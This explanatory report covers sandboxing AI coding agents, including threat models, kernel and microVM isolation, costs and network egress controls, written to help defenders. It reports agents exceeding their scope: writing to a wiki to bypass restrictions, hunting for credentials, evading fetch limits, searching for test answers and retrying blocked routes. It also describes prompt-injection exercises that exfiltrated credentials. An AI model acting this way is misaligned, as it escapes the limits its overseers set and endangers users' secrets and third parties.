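# Sandboxes for AI agents that run code, and what changes when a scanner is connected to an execution pipeline

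## What is a sandbox for an AI agent, and what does it protect?

A sandbox is an environment that limits what code running inside it can read, change or contact. Programmers used sandboxes to run untrusted software long before language models existed. The practice matters for AI because models now write and run programs, often on machines that also hold private files and passwords and have an open network connection. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs its commands in a sandbox by default. OpenAI's documentation page *Sandbox* explains that the boundary lets the agent work on its own without unrestricted access to the user's machine.

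An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions that the text requests and returns the results. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that agency comes from the model and harness together rather than the model alone. Separating the model from the harness helps with security because the model cannot delete a file or send a message without the harness and operating system, and people can put limits on both.

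A developer might find a useful code repository (a project's source files and their history) by an author nobody on the team knows, and ask an agent to review it and report whether it is safe to use. The agent is then acting as a scanner, a program or agent that examines code, packages or systems for flaws or malware. The developer's company might also build the review into an execution pipeline, a chain of automated steps that installs, builds, tests or runs code, often with credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that prove to a system that their holder may use it). Such a pipeline relies on tool chaining, using the output of one tool as the input of another.

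### One request, from text to result

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces a request through Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the folder the agent is working in, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which typically runs on a server elsewhere. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as run a command or read a file. In the repository review, an early tool call might be to read the README file, the project's introductory notes, and a later one might be to run the project's tests. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request can go through this loop hundreds of times before the model stops making tool calls and writes its report.

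When the tool call is a command, the harness passes it to the operating system, which starts a process, a running program with its own share of memory. A process can do arithmetic on its own, but it needs the kernel to open a file, start another program or send anything over the network. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware. Each request to it is called a system call.

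Saltzer and Schroeder described this arrangement in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A hardware switch, the "privileged state bit", is on only while a supervisor program runs. An ordinary program can turn it on only with an instruction that also hands control to the supervisor at a planned entry point. The supervisor and its planned entry points were the forerunners of today's kernel and system calls. So code from a stranger's repository has to go through the kernel for anything outside its own memory, unless it finds a flaw in the kernel or the hardware.

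Limits can be placed at several points along this path. The earliest is the prompt, where Codex includes a message describing the sandbox's file and network permissions and when the model should ask the user first. This message doesn't block any action. Enforcement means that software or hardware outside the model applies a limit, whatever the model decides.

The harness can enforce limits by checking each tool call against an allowlist (a list of permitted destinations or actions) and refusing anything not on it, or by asking a person for approval before acting. Neither check covers everything a command goes on to do. For example, one short, ordinary command can run a repository's tests, which contain whatever code the repository's author put in them. People also tire of being asked. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent accept 93% of permission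 prompts and that people stop paying close attention. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the 93% figure doesn't prove carelessness.

A limit enforced by the kernel covers more, because it applies to each file a process opens and each connection it attempts. Codex uses the built-in Seatbelt framework on macOS and a program called bubblewrap on Linux to set such limits. If a command starts other programs, such as a package manager or a test runner, they inherit the same limits. An operator who wants more separation can put the whole job in a container (a group of processes that share the machine's kernel but have a restricted view of the machine) or a microVM (a small virtual machine with its own kernel, separated from the host by hardware virtualization). Network filters can control egress, the traffic leaving the sandbox. The harness can also inspect a command's output before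 the model reads it, as Claude Code does in its "auto mode".

OpenAI's documentation distinguishes two of these controls. The sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask first. By default, the agent can read files, edit within its working folder and run routine commands there. In a stricter mode, it needs approval for anything beyond reading, while a full-access mode removes the file and network limits.

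Bolin points out that the sandbox applies only to the shell tool that comes with Codex, which runs commands. Tools that a user attaches through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting outside tools to a model) run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. If our developer has attached a company database this way, the sandbox restricts the reviewing agent's commands but not its database queries, a gap that a user could easily overlook.

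### What there is to protect

How good a limit is depends on the threat model, a description of what the designer wants to protect, from whom, against which routes of access, and under what assumptions. Saltzer and Schroeder sorted violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification of information, and unauthorized denial of its use. They also warned that preventing every unauthorized use is a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because the designer would have to show that no possible threat was overlooked.

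In the repository review, the sandbox first protects the host, the machine on which it runs. If code from the repository escapes and runs directly on the developer's laptop, the developer has suffered remote code execution, meaning that an outsider's code has run on a machine whose owner did not intend to run it. The sandbox also protects secrets, which may be worth more than the laptop. A development machine can hold credentials for code hosting, cloud accounts and company databases. A thief needs to read each of them only once, so restricting writes is not enough to protect them. If the company runs its reviews on a shared server, the sandbox also protects neighbouring workloads, which are other people's programs on the same hardware. Hostile code could read their data or use up the memory and processor time they need.

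A sandbox also protects third parties on the internet, because an agent with a network connection can harm people who have no dealings with its operator. This goes beyond Saltzer and Schroeder's concern, which was information stored in the computer. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations.

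eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) describes a milder case. OpenAI intended its agents to read the internet but not write to it. The agents found that they could write to a German programming wiki, used it as a message board, and kept posting after its administrator began deleting their pages. A sandbox designed only to protect the operator's own machine would not have prevented either incident.

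Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes sandbox escapes, in which a model exploits a flaw in the sandbox to reach systems outside it, from misconfigurations, in which someone has set the limits wrongly. The company searched recent internal evaluations of pre-release models and found no escapes in the evaluations run inside its sandbox tooling. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems.

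The edge of the sandbox is a trust boundary, which means that data or requests crossing it need checking because the two sides deserve different degrees of trust. There is a less visible trust boundary between the developer's request and the contents of the repository. The request and the contents both reach the model as text in the same prompt.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's threat model for Claude Code distinguishes several reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. One is an honest mistake about how far an action's effects reach. For example, the agent might assume that a shared resource is a test copy, or that a colleague's branch is its own. During the repository review, it might delete a folder that looks like leftover build output but holds the only copy of the developer's notes.

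Another is prompt injection, which is text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) divides it into direct injection, where the attacker is the user, and indirect injection, where the attacker owns or supplies outside material that the agent processes. The repository review is exposed to indirect injection because the unknown author controls the README, the code comments and the messages the tests print, and the harness adds all of them to the prompt. The paper also describes unintentional injection, such as when a badly worded request overrides a system's instructions, but those cases fit better under honest mistakes because no attacker is involved.

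It is unclear how often injection still works against the best-defended agents. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, compares two results. A test that Anthropic commissioned recorded no successful injections in 72 scenarios run ten times each, while a researcher reported in late August 2026 that most of a handful of attempts had succeeded. The fixed test is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who studies it, so the developer should plan for possible injection.

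The remaining source of harm is an agent that has understood its goal and hasn't been hijacked, but oversteps its bounds to finish the task. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case where an agent hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching settings and configuration files for other credentials. The reviewing agent could do the same if the project's tests needed a password for a private server and the developer's home folder contained one.

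Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns agents going beyond what they were asked or allowed to do. By June, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its scope and did something deceptive. METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests and otherwise relied mainly on what companies had published, so the count is a poor guide to how often such cases occur. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the research group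 Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour in several developers' models suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training.

Real incidents can be hard to classify. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems during security exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. This looks like an honest mistake, at least partly by the evaluators. Yet when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions.

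Anthropic calls the models' behaviour in these incidents misaligned, but says the models pursued no aim beyond the exercise they had been given and in some cases tried to stop the task. Its threat model for Claude Code separately lists a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues its own goal. When Anthropic published that threat model, it said it did not see this in practice.

Anthropic notes that the defence in all of these cases is to block the action. An enforced limit works without knowing the motive. The cases differ in what happens after the block. A mistaken agent may well give up, an overstepping one is likely to look for another route, and an attacker who has planted instructions may have prepared for the refusal, so a sandbox that has only stopped accidents has not been tested much.

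### The confinement problem and three design principles

The problem of running someone else's program near one's own data is more than fifty years old. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who has to give data to a service, meaning a program that someone else wrote. Even if the service can access nothing else, it can still pass that data to its owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. He observed that poor work shows in a service's output, while a leak generally leaves no sign. The developer in our example might spot a poor review but would find it much harder to notice that a credential had been copied.

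Lampson grouped the escape routes into three kinds of channel:

- Storage channels, such as a file that the service writes and its owner later reads.
- Legitimate channels that the service needs anyway, his example being the bill it sends.
- Covert channels, which nobody intended for communication at all. A program can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can read the variation as a signal.

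Lampson wrote that forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be sufficient but quite impractical. He proposed a transitive rule instead, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. The same rule is relevant to the tools attached to Codex. Suppose the repository's tests run without network access and print some text, the harness passes the text to the model, and the model sends it to a tool outside the sandbox. The data has then left the sandbox even though the tests were confined. Closing every channel may also take too many resources, and Lampson accepted that a customer might settle for a limit on how much can leak through the covert ones.

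Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles two years later, as warnings more than absolute rules. Three of them come up constantly with agents.

Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. The reviewing agent needs to read the repository and write a report, but it doesn't need the developer's cloud credentials. If the sandbox doesn't contain them, the agent can't reach them by mistake, because of an injected instruction, or as a shortcut to finish its task.

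The principle of fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is to deny access unless there is a reason to permit it. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. Suppose the sandbox may contact only the sites on an allowlist, and the developer forgets one that the project needs. The installation fails, and the developer finds out at once. If the list instead named forbidden sites, a forgotten site would stay reachable, and the developer might never notice during normal use.

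Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, so Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Coding agents offer a similar shortcut. OpenAI says that Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action. If a developer gives standing approval to the command that runs a repository's tests outside the sandbox, and the agent later fetches a new version of the repository, the same command runs different code under the old approval.

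In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) found that least privilege had become a standard part of security practice, but complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

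## How do the isolation methods work, and how strong is each?

Complete mediation requires some piece of code to check every request a program makes. The common isolation methods differ mainly in which code does the checking and what an attacker gains by finding a flaw in it. To compare them, suppose one of the tests in the unfamiliar repository tries to open a file of cloud credentials in the developer's home folder.

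With no sandbox, the request succeeds. The test makes a system call that gives the kernel the file's path. The kernel finds the file, confirms that the developer's account may read it, and returns a number that the test can use to read the contents. Ordinary file permissions protect users from one another, but they do little to protect users from the programs they start, because those programs run with the user's rights.

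### Operating-system rules on a process

The lightest method leaves the test on the developer's machine as an ordinary process and gives the kernel extra rules for it. Linux has several tools for this, and sandboxes often combine them:

- Seccomp filters system calls. The kernel runs a small filter program on each call before acting on it, and the filter can allow the call, refuse it or refer it to another process. The filter receives only the call's number and raw arguments. When a program opens a file, the relevant argument is the memory address of the path, which the filter can't look up. Seccomp can therefore forbid whole kinds of system call, but it can't tell the credentials file from the project's source code.
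- Landlock restricts access to files and, in newer versions, to network ports. A process gives the kernel a list of folders that it and its children may use, and the kernel checks every later open request against the list. The process can tighten these rules afterwards but can't loosen them.
- Bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the file system, containing only the folders that the user or the harness selected. If the home folder isn't among them, the kernel reports that the credentials file doesn't exist.

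On macOS, Seatbelt does a similar job. The kernel compares each operation with a profile of permitted and forbidden operations attached to the process.

Under seccomp and Landlock together, the test's request goes straight to the host's kernel. The seccomp filter lets it through because almost every program has to open files. Landlock then refuses it because the home folder isn't on the list. The host's kernel makes this decision, so the boundary holds only if the large amount of kernel code the test can still reach has no exploitable flaws. An attacker who takes over the kernel can ignore the rules and read every file on the machine and the memory of every other program. Seccomp reduces the risk by blocking system calls the test doesn't need.

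Badly chosen rules can expose the same file without any flaw in the kernel. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, sandboxed commands can by default write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, but blocking reads of the home folder takes a further setting. If the rules limited only writing, the kernel would let the test read the credentials file.

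### Sandlock

Rules fixed in advance suit agents poorly, because nobody knows beforehand which commands an agent will run. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux process sandbox that tries to address this problem without administrator rights or a container image. It sorts rules by when there is enough information to apply them. When a rule can be settled before the command starts, such as which folders it may read, Sandlock loads it into Landlock or seccomp and the kernel enforces it. Other rules depend on what the program does as it runs, such as which address it tries to contact. For these, seccomp pauses the system call and refers it to a supervisor, a separate program that can allow the call, refuse it or carry it out on the command's behalf.

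Checking outside the kernel can create a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race. After a supervisor approves a network address, another thread of the sandboxed program can replace it before the kernel reads it again. Sandlock's supervisor avoids this by copying the address, checking the copy and using that copy to make the connection itself. Sandlock leaves file paths to Landlock for the same reason, because the kernel then both checks the path and opens the file. Where Sandlock can't apply a rule without a race, it refuses the operation. It also refuses to start on Linux versions before 6.12, which lack some of the Landlock features it needs. Both refusals follow the principle of fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

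The supervisor can also redirect a command's file changes to a separate area, so the user can inspect them before keeping or discarding them. A developer can give each command in a chain different rules. For example, one command might read a private file and pass text to another that can't open the file. Wang and Zheng point out that Sandlock limits what each command can reach but not what it writes to the next one, so a compromised command can still pass harmful text down the chain.

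Wang and Zheng ran ten checks on Sandlock, including reads outside the permitted folders, connections to unlisted hosts and attempts to exceed a memory limit. Sandlock enforced its rules in all ten. The checks tested whether the features work, and a determined attacker would try other things. Sandlock's threat model assumes that the host's kernel, the supervisor and the software that starts the sandbox are sound. It excludes kernel flaws and deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources. Sandlock counts memory by watching the calls that request it, which is good enough for a buggy program but, as Wang and Zheng acknowledge, weaker than the kernel's own accounting against a hostile one.

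### Containers

Control groups, or cgroups, do that accounting and are one of the two kernel features behind containers. They limit how much memory and processor time a group of processes may use, and how many processes it may contain. The other feature, namespaces, gives the group its own view of the machine, with a separate file tree, process list and set of network connections. Bubblewrap also relies on namespaces, so process sandboxes and containers overlap. In practice, a container usually comes with an image, a packaged file tree with its own programs and libraries, while bubblewrap usually shows the command selected parts of the host's files.

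The test's request again goes to the host's kernel, but the kernel now looks up the path starting from the top of the container's file tree. Unless somebody has attached the developer's home folder, it isn't in that tree and the request fails. Cgroups don't affect this lookup, though they would stop the test from using up the machine's memory.

The host's kernel still has to be free of exploitable flaws, and so does the container runtime, which sets up the namespaces and starts the first process. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites a flaw in runc, a runtime on which many agent sandboxes depend. Runc left open a link to a folder on the host, which a specially made container could use to reach the host's file system. No namespace rule could make up for this flaw, because it was in the runtime's setup work. Runc's developers have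 since fixed it.

A flaw in the kernel exposes the host and every other container on it. Ordinary commands can trigger such a flaw, as well as attacks. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One agent ran an ordinary text search from the top of the file tree, which read a special file that exposes kernel information, triggered a kernel bug and crashed the kernel. Another agent was supposed to send attack commands to a separate target machine in a security exercise, but ran them in its own container and crashed the kernel there. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, which adds a boundary between such crashes and the physical server.

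DeepSeek's agents also searched the platform's own files for answers to their test tasks. After DeepSeek restricted access to those files, one agent tried to read them through a different file-system operation, which corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down. Checking every access, known as complete mediation, is hard partly because an operating system offers several routes to the same data.

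### gVisor

gVisor, which Google developed, puts another kernel between the program and the host's kernel. This kernel, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program on the host. It reimplements much of the Linux system-call interface in Go, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors.

When the test tries to open the credentials file, gVisor intercepts the call and passes it to the Sentry, which searches the container's file tree and finds nothing. If the test is allowed to open a file, the Sentry gets the contents from the host through a much smaller set of operations than Linux normally offers programs.

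The Sentry therefore makes the decision, but a flaw in it doesn't immediately give an attacker control of the host. The attacker would control a host process that gVisor has already confined with seccomp and namespaces, and would usually need another flaw to get further. Many flaws in the host kernel are out of the test's reach because its calls never run the code that contains them. A flaw in the part of the host kernel that the Sentry uses is still dangerous.

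gVisor's extra layer slows every system call, and some build tools depend on details of Linux that it may not reproduce. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports on healthcare agents running under gVisor on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. Opening a network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, and reading files in sequence was about 20 to 40% slower. The paper argues that users won't notice, because the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. That's reasonable for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model, but a scanner that reads thousands of files between responses could slow down noticeably.

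### MicroVMs

The operating system inside a microVM is called the guest. A program called a virtual machine monitor gives it a few simple devices, such as a virtual disk and network card. On Linux, the monitor usually works with KVM, the part of the host's kernel that controls the processor's virtualization features. Amazon's Firecracker is a monitor that provides very few virtual devices. Kata Containers starts containers inside lightweight virtual machines, so developers can use these machines with ordinary container tools.

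Here the test's request goes to the guest's kernel, which searches the virtual disk. The developer's credentials aren't on that disk. If the test instead opens a file that is there, and the guest doesn't already have the contents in memory, the guest's kernel requests the file's blocks from the virtual disk by number. KVM passes control to Firecracker, which reads those blocks from a disk image on the host and copies them into the guest's memory. Firecracker never receives a file path, so the test can't use it to request a file in the home folder.

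The guest's kernel controls which programs may open which files inside the guest. The host's safety depends on the soundness of the processor, KVM and the monitor, not of the guest's kernel. A flaw in the guest's kernel exposes the contents of the guest, including any secrets the operator put there. A flaw in the host's kernel matters if the attacker can reach it through KVM or the monitor, which is a much narrower route than the full set of Linux system calls.

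Hosting companies have a strong reason to use this separation, since they run code for customers who can't be expected to trust one another. *Tide* (2026) describes hosted agent platforms that give each agent its own microVM, which contains both the harness and the tools.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) applies the method on the developer's own Mac, using Apple's virtualization software and a small Linux kernel from the Kata project. Each session starts a new microVM, and software the user installs carries over only if the user saves it. The threat model treats the agent as the adversary, whether it misbehaves because of an injected instruction or the model's own error.

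SideKernel automatically shares the folder in which the user starts it. The sharing software sends the host requests for files rather than disk blocks, so more host code has to be free of flaws. The agent can also read, change or delete anything in the shared folder. Prasakis accepts that risk because a coding agent has to work on the developer's files. Any other file can enter the microVM only if the user approves it from outside the microVM.

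Docker sells a similar product, Docker Sandboxes, which according to Prasakis also shares the working folder automatically. An agent inside the microVM can change a file in that folder, and a developer may later run the file on the host, so Docker's claim that its microVMs leave "no path back to the host" is too strong.

MicroVMs expose less code to an attacker than containers do, so by that measure they are stronger. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM over their own process sandbox where hostile customers share a machine. But Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on how agents execute code and found that researchers had almost never compared isolation designs on a shared benchmark. Prasakis agrees that containers are weaker than microVMs but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, because the answer depends on the threat model. A process sandbox with well-chosen rules may do better in practice than a microVM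 that has access to the user's whole home folder.

### Administrator rights inside a microVM

Agents often need administrator rights (known on Linux as root) for ordinary work, such as installing a compiler or starting a database. This requires caution in a container, because root there has the same user number as root on the host unless the operator maps the container's accounts to less powerful ones. Without that mapping, the host's kernel has to restrict the container's root by removing particular powers, and a single wrong setting may undo the restriction.

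In a microVM, root privileges apply only inside the guest. An agent with root can read every file in the guest, install drivers and even replace the kernel, but it gains no privileges on the host. The monitor offers the same virtual disk and network card to every guest account. A designer who chooses a microVM should already assume that an attacker might take over the guest's kernel, so giving the agent root adds little risk. Prasakis explicitly assumes that the adversary is fully privileged inside the sandbox.

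Root access inside the guest still adds some risk. Hostile code with root can send unusual requests directly to the virtual devices in search of a flaw in the monitor, while code without root would normally need a flaw in the guest's kernel first. Code with root can also switch off a firewall or logging program that runs inside the guest, so limits that have to withstand a hostile agent belong outside the guest.

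### What each method costs

Start time matters most when the harness creates a new sandbox for every command. Wang and Zheng note that a task may run dozens of short commands a minute. By their figures, starting sandboxes for thirty commands would take about eight seconds in total with Docker and a fifth of a second with Sandlock. An operator can avoid most of the difference by keeping one container for the whole task. DeepSeek does this, and its containers run for a median of 17.4 minutes.

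Fetching software can take far longer than starting the container. *Readie* (2026) measured a container whose image was not yet on the host and found that it took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15.0 seconds of downloading and unpacking. In a related test with a large shared image, restoring a snapshot (a saved copy of a running sandbox) took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) timed snapshots of whole microVMs, including those of the sandbox platform E2B.

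The table lists the available measurements. A dash means the source gives no figure. The rows come from different machines and workloads, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | Time to start | Number per server | Slowdown while running | Test conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process rules (Sandlock) | About 6 ms, 5 ms of it due to the sandbox | – | None measurable on Redis, a database | Six-core PC with 8 GB of memory, Linux 6.18; median of 20 starts and 5 database runs | Wang and Zheng |
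| Process rules (bubblewrap or the similar firejail) | About 30 ms | – | – | Not stated | Wang and Zheng |
| Container (Docker) | About 44 times as long as Sandlock, or roughly 260 ms | – | Redis handled about 24% fewer requests | Same PC as Sandlock | Wang and Zheng |
| Container, image not on the host | 17.4 s | – | – | Custom image; time includes loading three software packages | *Readie* |
| Container (DSec) | – | At least 3,200 | – | DeepSeek's production servers; containers inside virtual machines | Huang and colleagues |
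| gVisor | About 200 ms | – | – | Not stated | Wang and Zheng |
| gVisor | – | – | 2 to 5 ms per new connection; sequential reads 20 to 40% slower | Healthcare agents on Kubernetes | *Caging the Agents* |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | About 100 ms | – | – | Not stated | Wang and Zheng |
| MicroVM (E2B), restored from a snapshot | 425 ms on average | – | – | 96-core server; replayed coding tasks | Dong and colleagues |
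| MicroVM (Firecracker in DSec) | – | At least 800 | – | DeepSeek's production servers | Huang and colleagues |

The figures without test conditions come from a feature comparison in the Sandlock paper. Wang and Zheng benchmarked only Sandlock, Docker and the bare machine, so their numbers don't establish that Firecracker starts faster than gVisor.

None of these sources gives a clear figure for how much memory one sandbox needs. The number of sandboxes per server is an indirect guide, and Huang and colleagues present their numbers as levels at which the platform ran stably, not as limits. A server can hold that many because about 90% of the sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request. Memory is harder to share because the host and the guest may each keep a copy of the same file data, and a guest doesn't automatically return memory it has stopped using.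 In a test with Firecracker, letting microVMs share one copy of their read-only files cut peak memory use on the host by 40.2%.

### Checkpoints and rollback

Sandboxes can also let an operator undo an agent's actions. A checkpoint records the sandbox's state, and a rollback restores it. The developer could take a checkpoint before running the repository's tests and roll back afterwards, so that nothing the tests installed or changed would affect the rest of the review.

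A proper rollback has to restore running programs as well as files. Otherwise, a program may continue with data in memory that no longer matches the disk. Copying all the memory and files is slow, but Dong and colleagues found that an average step in the coding tasks they studied changed only 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

DeltaBox saves only the changes. For files, it freezes the layer that holds recent edits and puts a new, empty layer on top, so it can go back by switching layers. For programs, it keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process and creates a new process from it when needed. The new process shares the frozen copy's memory until one of them changes something. DeltaBox makes its checkpoints while the agent waits for the model.

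Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox on problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, using a search method that often abandons one attempt and returns to an earlier point. A checkpoint took 10.83 milliseconds of work on average, compared with 1,072 for E2B, and a rollback took 1.86 milliseconds, compared with 425. Over whole tasks, DeltaBox added 1 to 2% to the time spent on the model and its actions, while E2B added 64 to 86%.

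Part of this speed comes from rolling back processes inside a running microVM instead of restoring the whole machine. The attempts at a task share one guest kernel, so an attempt that damaged the kernel could affect the others. A rollback also can't retrieve anything that has left the sandbox, such as credentials that a test has already sent to a stranger.

### What coding agents use by default

Codex and Claude Code both use process rules on a developer's machine, but only Codex applies them by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's network access is also off by default. In the mode OpenAI recommends for most tasks, Codex must ask before using the internet or going beyond the working folder. Windows had no ready-made equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap, so OpenAI built a sandbox for it.

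Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, it uses Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* cites avoiding container overhead as one reason for this design. The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in file tools run outside it and follow permission rules in the harness, so a sandbox rule that stops a shell command from reading the credentials file doesn't stop the file-reading tool. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, but users can run it in WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment, and use the Linux sandbox there.

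Two further defaults weaken the sandbox even after a user has turned it on. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The approval needed for a retry depends on the permission mode, and the most permissive mode requires none. Administrators can disable both behaviours, and a company that relies on the sandbox for security should do so.

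Other products also leave the choice to the user. Snowflake, a data company, offers Seatbelt and bubblewrap in its coding agent, and its *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* gives the command for turning them on. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* calls gVisor the strongest isolation available for its agent, but users have to select it by name.

MicroVMs are more common where a company hosts the agent or the user installs a separate sandbox. Docker Sandboxes runs agents without approval prompts by default. Docker also turns off the built-in sandbox of Google's Gemini agent, reasoning that the microVM already provides isolation. This avoids the trouble of running one sandbox inside another, but it removes a layer that could have protected some files in the microVM from the agent's commands.

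### How many people use a sandbox

Prasakis surveyed coding-agent users before building SideKernel. Of the 80 people who answered an online form, 68 used coding agents. Of those, 26 (38.2%) said they currently used an isolation environment for their agents, seven had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one.

The respondents came from Prasakis's professional network, a startup community in Zurich, and course forums and chat channels at Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in security. Prasakis treats the survey as an informal signal and thinks adoption among developers in general is probably lower, because this group knew more about security than most.

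The survey's wording, on the other hand, may have led it to undercount sandbox users. Of the 35 respondents who said they had never used an isolation environment, seven said their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient, so at least some of them probably had one. Counting all seven as sandbox users would bring the total to 33 of 68, still just under half. Codex users may also have been working in a sandbox without thinking of it as an isolation environment. But 59 of the 68 used Claude Code, where they would have had to turn the sandbox on. The survey supports the claim that many technically skilled people run agents without a sandbox, but it can't be used to estimate the percentage reliably.

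The 33 current and former users complained most often about having to set up tools and logins again and about network connections, with eight mentions each. Seven complained about sharing files. Prasakis designed SideKernel around these problems, then checked it and four other microVM sandboxes for 23 related features. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and the other three had 12 each. Prasakis built SideKernel and also wrote and scored the tests, which measure convenience more than security. SideKernel has had no formal security review.

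Of the 35 respondents who had never tried a sandbox, 21 said they had never considered using one, while only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. Inconvenience may therefore not be the main obstacle for this group. An easier product wouldn't help the 21 much unless somebody told them about it or their agent came with its sandbox already on.

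## What should be allowed to cross the sandbox boundary?

A user who turns on a sandbox still has to decide what to put in it and what may leave it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a security exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude could read the employee's cloud credentials and had an open network connection. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials to an outside server in 24 of those runs.

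Moving all of this into a microVM would not have prevented the leak if the credentials and the connection had gone in too. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) points out that code doesn't need to escape a microVM to send out whatever it can read there. Tuttle writes for Vercel, a cloud company that sells sandboxes, but the exercise at Anthropic supports the point. Either keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the outside server would have stopped the leak.

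### Network traffic

The strictest policy is no network access. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) presents a design for running agents on Kubernetes in which sandboxes typically get no outside connection. A task that needs one has to go through an approval step and a proxy, a program that relays and inspects its traffic. A complete block has to include DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, because a lookup can carry data out. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* warns that an allowlist containing only address ranges leaves DNS open, even if all the ranges are private.

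An agent can do most of a source-code review without a network connection. It can still contact its model if the harness runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic set up Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, this way after finding that a virtual machine failure otherwise made the whole product unusable. But an agent with no connection can't fetch a repository or install a package.

An allowlist lets the sandbox connect only to selected destinations, usually listed by domain because the IP addresses of outside services change. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under security restrictions, used a fixed list of 205 developer domains, adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web. Such a list blocks most of the internet, but each domain may offer many functions that the task doesn't need.

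Claude Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's online interface because the product can't work without it. An outside party showed that a malicious file in the user's shared folder could lead Claude to upload other files through that interface to an attacker's account. The proxy checked that the destination was on the list, but didn't check whose account the request used. Anthropic has since added that check and now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it permits every function the agent can reach through the domain.

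Approving one host name can also give a program access to more than one site. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple filter reads only the host name that a program sends unencrypted at the start of a connection. Several sites may share the server behind that name. Vercel therefore warns that its ordinary domain rules don't control which site finally handles a request, and recommends allowing narrow, single-purpose names.

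A filtering proxy decrypts each request, checks it, and encrypts it again before sending it on. The operator installs a certificate in the sandbox so that programs there trust the proxy. Because the proxy can read the request, its rules can cover the path, meaning the part of the site, and the method, which indicates whether the request is meant to fetch or send data. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes a proxy that uses rules of this kind, includes ready-made sets for common package registries, and refuses everything else. The proxy returns the reason for a refusal at once, so tools fail quickly instead of hanging. It can also log what it would refuse without blocking anything, so an operator can test a policy before enforcing it.

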